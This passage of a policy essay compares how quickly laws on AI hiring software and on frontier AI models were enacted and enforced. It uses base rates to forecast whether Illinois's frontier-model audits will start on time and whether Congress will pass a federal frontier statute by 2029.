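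The best argument against waiting is that opposition to regulation grows in the meantime. Wansley cites fracking and e-cigarettes, where no powerful coalition opposed regulation until the industries became large. He proposes letting agencies temporarily ban a risky technology while they run experiments on it, after which they would have to write rules or lift the ban. This would give regulators the information that Dickinson and Frazier want without giving companies time to entrench themselves. But Wansley accepts that experiments cannot answer questions of value, such as which measure of fairness a risk score should satisfy. He also doubts that such experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks.

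Later hiring laws are weaker on testing than earlier ones, which fits Wansley's account. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that no other jurisdiction has copied New York City's model, and that Colorado and Connecticut both chose notice over bias audits. An Illinois bill that would have required yearly impact assessments also failed, according to Byte Back (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a new generation of laws that require auditing, but the laws Colorado and Connecticut enacted don't require it for hiring. Legislators may have given way to employers, concluded from New York City's low compliance that audits don't work, or both. The votes alone don't show which.

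Time also helps only if lawmakers use it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU's Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the 2026 changes were more cosmetic than real and mostly delayed the rules. She objects to overregulation, unlike the civil society groups that opposed the delay, but neither thought the changes improved the law much. At least one change did improve it, by letting employers use data on race and health to test for bias.

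The delay affected applicants. The vendor pymetrics scored all 4.2 million applications in the 2026 study after the Reuters story and before anyone could enforce a rule on biased hiring software. However, a rule like New York City's would not have forced employers to stop using a biased tool.

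## Whether the record can forecast rules for frontier AI

California enacted a law on frontier AI on September 29, 2025, and companies had to comply three months later, 3.1 years after the launch of ChatGPT. The first enforceable state rule on biased hiring software in the US came seven years after the Reuters story about Amazon, so a forecaster using the hiring record would have expected California to take much longer. The record is more useful for predicting what happens to a law after it is enacted, but even there it supports only rough odds.

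### The frontier rules so far

The oldest binding rules aimed at frontier AI are in the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and the EU then "scrambled" to modify it for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026. It can now demand access to a model for testing and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). No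 fine is known as of December 5, 2026.

California's first attempt, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, failed. It would have put duties on companies that develop frontier models and on those that rent out computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong pushback from the industry, and commissioned a report on what to do instead. A year later he signed Wiener's much lighter SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

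New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the rewrite cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended law applies from January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE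 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The change to January 2027 is better understood as the last step of a deal that Hochul made before signing than as a delay, which is how Morrison Foerster describes it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had already given that date in December. The count of postponements below therefore excludes the change.

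Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It covers foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2028, these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

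The Act has several effective dates, which are easy to get wrong. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives January 1, 2028, for the whole law. Under the Act's text, large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, but the framework and the audit are not required until January 1, 2028.

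| Field | EU, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315, audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | August 1, 2024 | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| Application | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Start of enforcement | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
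| First penalty | None known | None known | Not yet | Not yet |
| Current status | In effect | In effect | Enacted but not yet applicable | Enacted but not yet applicable |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, several hundred times the first fine in any of the three states. Only a state's attorney general can sue under its law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

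The Trump administration wants one light federal standard to override, or preempt, these state laws. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On December 11 of that year, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The executive order cannot repeal state laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and it exempted laws on child safety, data center permits and state purchasing, according to State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the industry. EPIC, the privacy group that filed the HireVue complaint, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court is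 known to have blocked a state's frontier AI law.

A federal statute would settle whether states can set their own AI rules, and several drafts exist. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a framework that would override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years and moved the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes other provisions on workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards. These gave opponents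 more to object to.

On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would set national duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, dies that day and has to be reintroduced.

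The federal government moved much faster where it already had power. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. On June 12 the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The block came about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos and, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, required no new statute.

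### Where the comparison holds

Many of the same legislatures have dealt with both hiring software and frontier AI. Illinois, New York and California have each regulated frontier AI and either hiring software or pretrial risk scores, and the EU's AI Act covers both hiring tools and general-purpose models. Governor Hochul of New York signed a frontier AI bill she thought too broad, as Governor Polis had done with Colorado's AI bill, and each legislature weakened its law before anyone had to comply. Hochul had a deal on the changes before she signed, and New York finished its rewrite in 98 days, while Colorado took two years and had to postpone its law.

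The companies affected have also won similar concessions. An early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations of models or audits of developers, as did SB 53 for part of 2025, but CSIS reports that both dropped the requirement before the final text. Dougherty writes that New York kept a single audit, but MultiState agrees with CSIS that no audit requirement survived there. SB 1047's requirement for a complete shutdown has not reappeared in any of the newer state bills that CSIS compared. Colorado and Connecticut likewise chose notice over bias audits in their hiring laws.

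CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed and that the ones close to what companies already did became law. That would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and received only five no votes in the Senate. HireVue's chief executive had supported Illinois's video interview law, possibly for the same reason.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, so the hiring rule most like it is the Illinois video law, which applied 1.2 years after the Reuters story. California's 3.1 years was slow by comparison. SB 315 is the only state frontier law that goes beyond disclosure, and the outside audits it requires start 5.1 years after ChatGPT's launch.

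Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty that those audits check only whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model. New York City's bias audit has a similar gap, because an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

A lack of standards is a problem in both fields. TechNet, the industry group that opposed Colorado's first law, told Illinois legislators that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The EU cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing its requirements for hiring tools.

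The EU's duties on general-purpose models, though, began on schedule under the same Act. Companies had a code of practice to follow, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission enforces the duties itself, so it did not have to wait for national governments to appoint authorities. The duties therefore took effect 28 months before the Act's rules for hiring software are due to, even though lawmakers had barely considered general-purpose models in 2021. Missing standards seem to delay a law mainly when many separate bodies have to be ready on the same day.

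### Where it breaks down

The hiring lags start from a published account of a disparity in a specific tool, but frontier AI laws mostly address harms that have not happened. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. No incident on that scale is known. Counted the same way as for hiring software, the lag for frontier AI has no starting point yet, and any law already in force has a negative lag.

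Other starting dates are possible, but each measures something else. ChatGPT's launch marks the release of a product rather than a harm. The Mythos announcement in April 2026 marks a capability, and it came after SB 53 was in force. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility in which someone used AI. People can argue about how much AI contributed to either event, and neither clearly meets the definition in his own law.

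The time from enactment to application transfers better to frontier AI than the total lag does, because measuring it doesn't require choosing a harm to count from and both of its dates come from official records. But it covers the smaller part of the total lag.

Frontier laws also bind very few companies. New York City's bias audit law covers thousands of employers, who decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Illinois will publish a list of registered large frontier developers. Coverage there depends partly on revenue, which is much harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gives a score. The "null compliance" that Wright and colleagues found in New York City is unlikely in Illinois, because the attorney general can read the framework of every developer on the list. But the few companies covered by frontier laws are rich enough to fight them in court. xAI has already sued Colorado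 over a law that was mostly about hiring, lending and housing.

Public attention is higher too, and a disaster could raise it suddenly, but it's hard to know how much that would speed up a statute. The best available test is the response to Mythos, which produced one fast action under old powers and one voluntary scheme. American regulators could respond to the 2010 flash crash within weeks because they already had authority over trading. Congress has given no agency comparable authority over frontier models, so a disaster might lead to quick orders from the president and a slower law.

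### Will Illinois's audits start on time?

This section counts the audits as starting on time if, on January 1, 2028, SB 315 legally requires large developers to hire an auditor, and no amendment, court order or federal law has delayed or removed that duty. The Act requires an audit every year but sets no deadline for the first report, so the public might not see one until 2029.

Twelve laws on hiring software and risk scores are past their original start dates. They are the six hiring rules in the postponement table and six risk score laws, two from California and one each from New Jersey, Idaho, New York and Illinois. Five did not start on time: the hiring rules of New York City, Colorado and the EU, Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act, and California's SB 10, which voters rejected before it applied.

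The simple share is 5 in 12, or 42 percent. With so few cases, forecasters often use Laplace's rule instead:

chance that the next case is late = (late cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

Laplace's rule gives the same answer as adding two imaginary laws to the record, one late and one on time. It is mainly useful for avoiding unwarranted certainty when the record is short. If all three laws in a record were late, the simple share would put the chance that the next one is late at 100%, while Laplace's rule would put it at 4 in 5. The two imaginary laws matter less as the record grows.

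| Comparable laws | Late | Total | Simple share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and risk score laws | 5 | 12 | 42% | 43% |
| Hiring laws only | 3 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Laws whose main duty is a new test or assessment | 3 | 4 | 75% | 67% |

The last row adjusts for audit duties. It contains New York City's bias audit, Colorado's 2024 law, the EU's high-risk duties and California's SB 36, which required agencies to validate their scores and was the only one not delayed. This row resembles SB 315 most closely, but it is also the weakest evidence, because the pattern was identified only after the delays had happened, and a search of twelve laws for a feature that the late ones share will probably find one. Even the full set of twelve is compatible with a true rate of delay anywhere from about 22 to 64 percent.

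A reasonable estimate is between 43 and 67 percent, with evidence for both the higher and lower ends. New York City's delays came while its agency was still writing the rules that defined an audit. Illinois's audit duty doesn't depend on any agency rule, and two of the largest developers supported the bill. California's SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose duties, the two frontier rules whose start dates have passed, both started on time. But neither of those rules requires an audit. Illinois has left 544 days between enactment and the first audits, longer than the gap in New York City, and legislators in two other states removed this same duty when companies objected. A federal law could also replace the Illinois duty. SB 315 already lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if that standard includes independent audits.

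These considerations roughly cancel out, leaving about a 55 percent chance that the audits start late or not at all. The estimate should change a good deal in 2027. The Illinois legislature can change the date by an ordinary majority only until May 31, 2027, because a bill passed later needs three-fifths of each house to take effect before the following June. If the date is unchanged when the spring session ends, the chance of an on-time start should rise from about 45 percent to well above 50 percent.

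### A federal frontier statute by December 2029

Congress offers almost no past successes to count. In April 2019, Democrats in both houses introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias. Neither it nor any other federal law on algorithmic hiring has passed in the 7.7 years since. Laplace's rule needs a number of separate trials, but here there is only a stretch of time in which nothing happened. A related formula handles that:

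chance of no law in the next t years = (T / (T + t))ᵃ

*T* is the number of years that have passed without a law, and *a* reflects what the forecaster believed before looking at the record. The formula assumes that laws arrive at a constant but unknown yearly rate. Each year without a law makes high rates less plausible, so the forecast chance of a law in the next few years falls as *T* grows.

We can think of a as a number of laws. Setting a to 1 is like assuming that one law arrived during the 7.7 years, a rate of about 13 percent a year, and setting it to 0.5 is like assuming half a law, or 6.5 percent a year. Statisticians have arguments for both values, and the data can't be used to choose between them because no law has arrived.

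For three more years, T / (T + t) is 7.7 / 10.7, or 0.72. With a = 1, that is the chance of no law, so the chance of at least one is 28 percent. With a = 0.5, the chance of no law is the square root of 0.72, or 0.85, so the chance of at least one is 15 percent.

The choice of record affects the answer at least as much as the value of *a* does. The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks federal AI bills. As of June 2026, the only enacted law on its list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. A forecaster who counts that law as a success has to add 1 to *a*.

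| Record | Years so far | Laws so far | Forecast with a = 0.5 | Forecast with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software, since April 2019 | 7.7 | 0 | 15% | 28% |
| Frontier AI, since ChatGPT's launch | 4.0 | 0 | 24% | 43% |
| Any AI harm, since April 2019 | 7.7 | 1 | 39% | 48% |

The hiring row is the most defensible place to start because it measures time from a bill that was before Congress, and a frontier statute would face the same committees and a similar dispute over state law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a poor comparison because it addressed a harm that almost nobody defends and put its duties on websites, not AI developers. But the hiring record is weak evidence about a subject on which the White House, the largest developers and members of both parties have all asked for a statute, so the middle of the hiring row, about 22 percent, looks low.

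The midterm results are a reason to raise it, since Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer that month, judged strong AI legislation much more likely but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. He remains president until January 2029, so for 25 of the 36 months a bill must satisfy him or win two-thirds of both houses. Trump wants to override state laws, many Democrats want strong duties on developers, and the FRONTIER Act gives each side part of what it wants. Companies also have a reason to want a deal because three state laws impose slightly different requirements. Nothing similar existed for most of the years in which Congress ignored hiring software.

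If the new Congress and these other changes double the odds, the forecast goes from 22 percent (odds of 0.28 to 1) to about 36 percent (0.56 to 1). The doubling is a judgment, and a reader who thinks that Trump and a Democratic Congress will agree on nothing should stay near 22 percent. The possibility of a disaster adds only 3 or 4 points, assuming a 10 percent chance of a major AI incident in the period and a 70 percent chance that Congress would then pass a law in time.

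The estimates above are for enactment, but the hiring rules had a median planned gap of 15 months between enactment and the start of duties. With the same gap, Congress would have to pass a frontier law by about September 2028 for its duties to start by December 2029. The formula gives a 10 to 19 percent chance of that, and doubling the odds brings the middle of the range to about 25 percent. Any postponement of the duties would lower the chance further.

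### What other forecasters expected

Published forecasts on AI legislation are few and mostly short-term. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd whether the federal government would enact a law that substantively regulates AI before January 1, 2026. The final forecast, from the days just before the deadline, was 1 percent, and no such law passed. This was easy to predict by then because Congress had almost no time left.

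In March 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance at 24 percent, but only 13 people had traded. A law that only penalizes states for regulating AI would also count, which makes a yes more likely. With four weeks left and no such law, 24 percent looks too high. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* described "long odds" for a federal standard within the year, which looks more accurate.

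A second prediction market, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, gave a 26 percent chance in May that the federal government would impose an AI safety requirement on private companies by the end of 2026. Executive orders count as well as statutes, so a president could have met the condition alone. The June order on access to new models probably doesn't qualify, because companies can decline to take part.

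Forecasters were less sure about New York. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* asked whether the bill would become law before February 7, 2026. One snapshot shows the crowd at 59 percent, up from about 31 percent a day earlier. Hochul signed the bill in December, so the crowd in that snapshot favored the correct outcome, but such a large jump in a day suggests that people were following news about one governor more than any record of past laws. The question also counted any signature as a yes, although the law companies must obey from January has maximum fines 90 percent lower than those in the bill the legislature passed.
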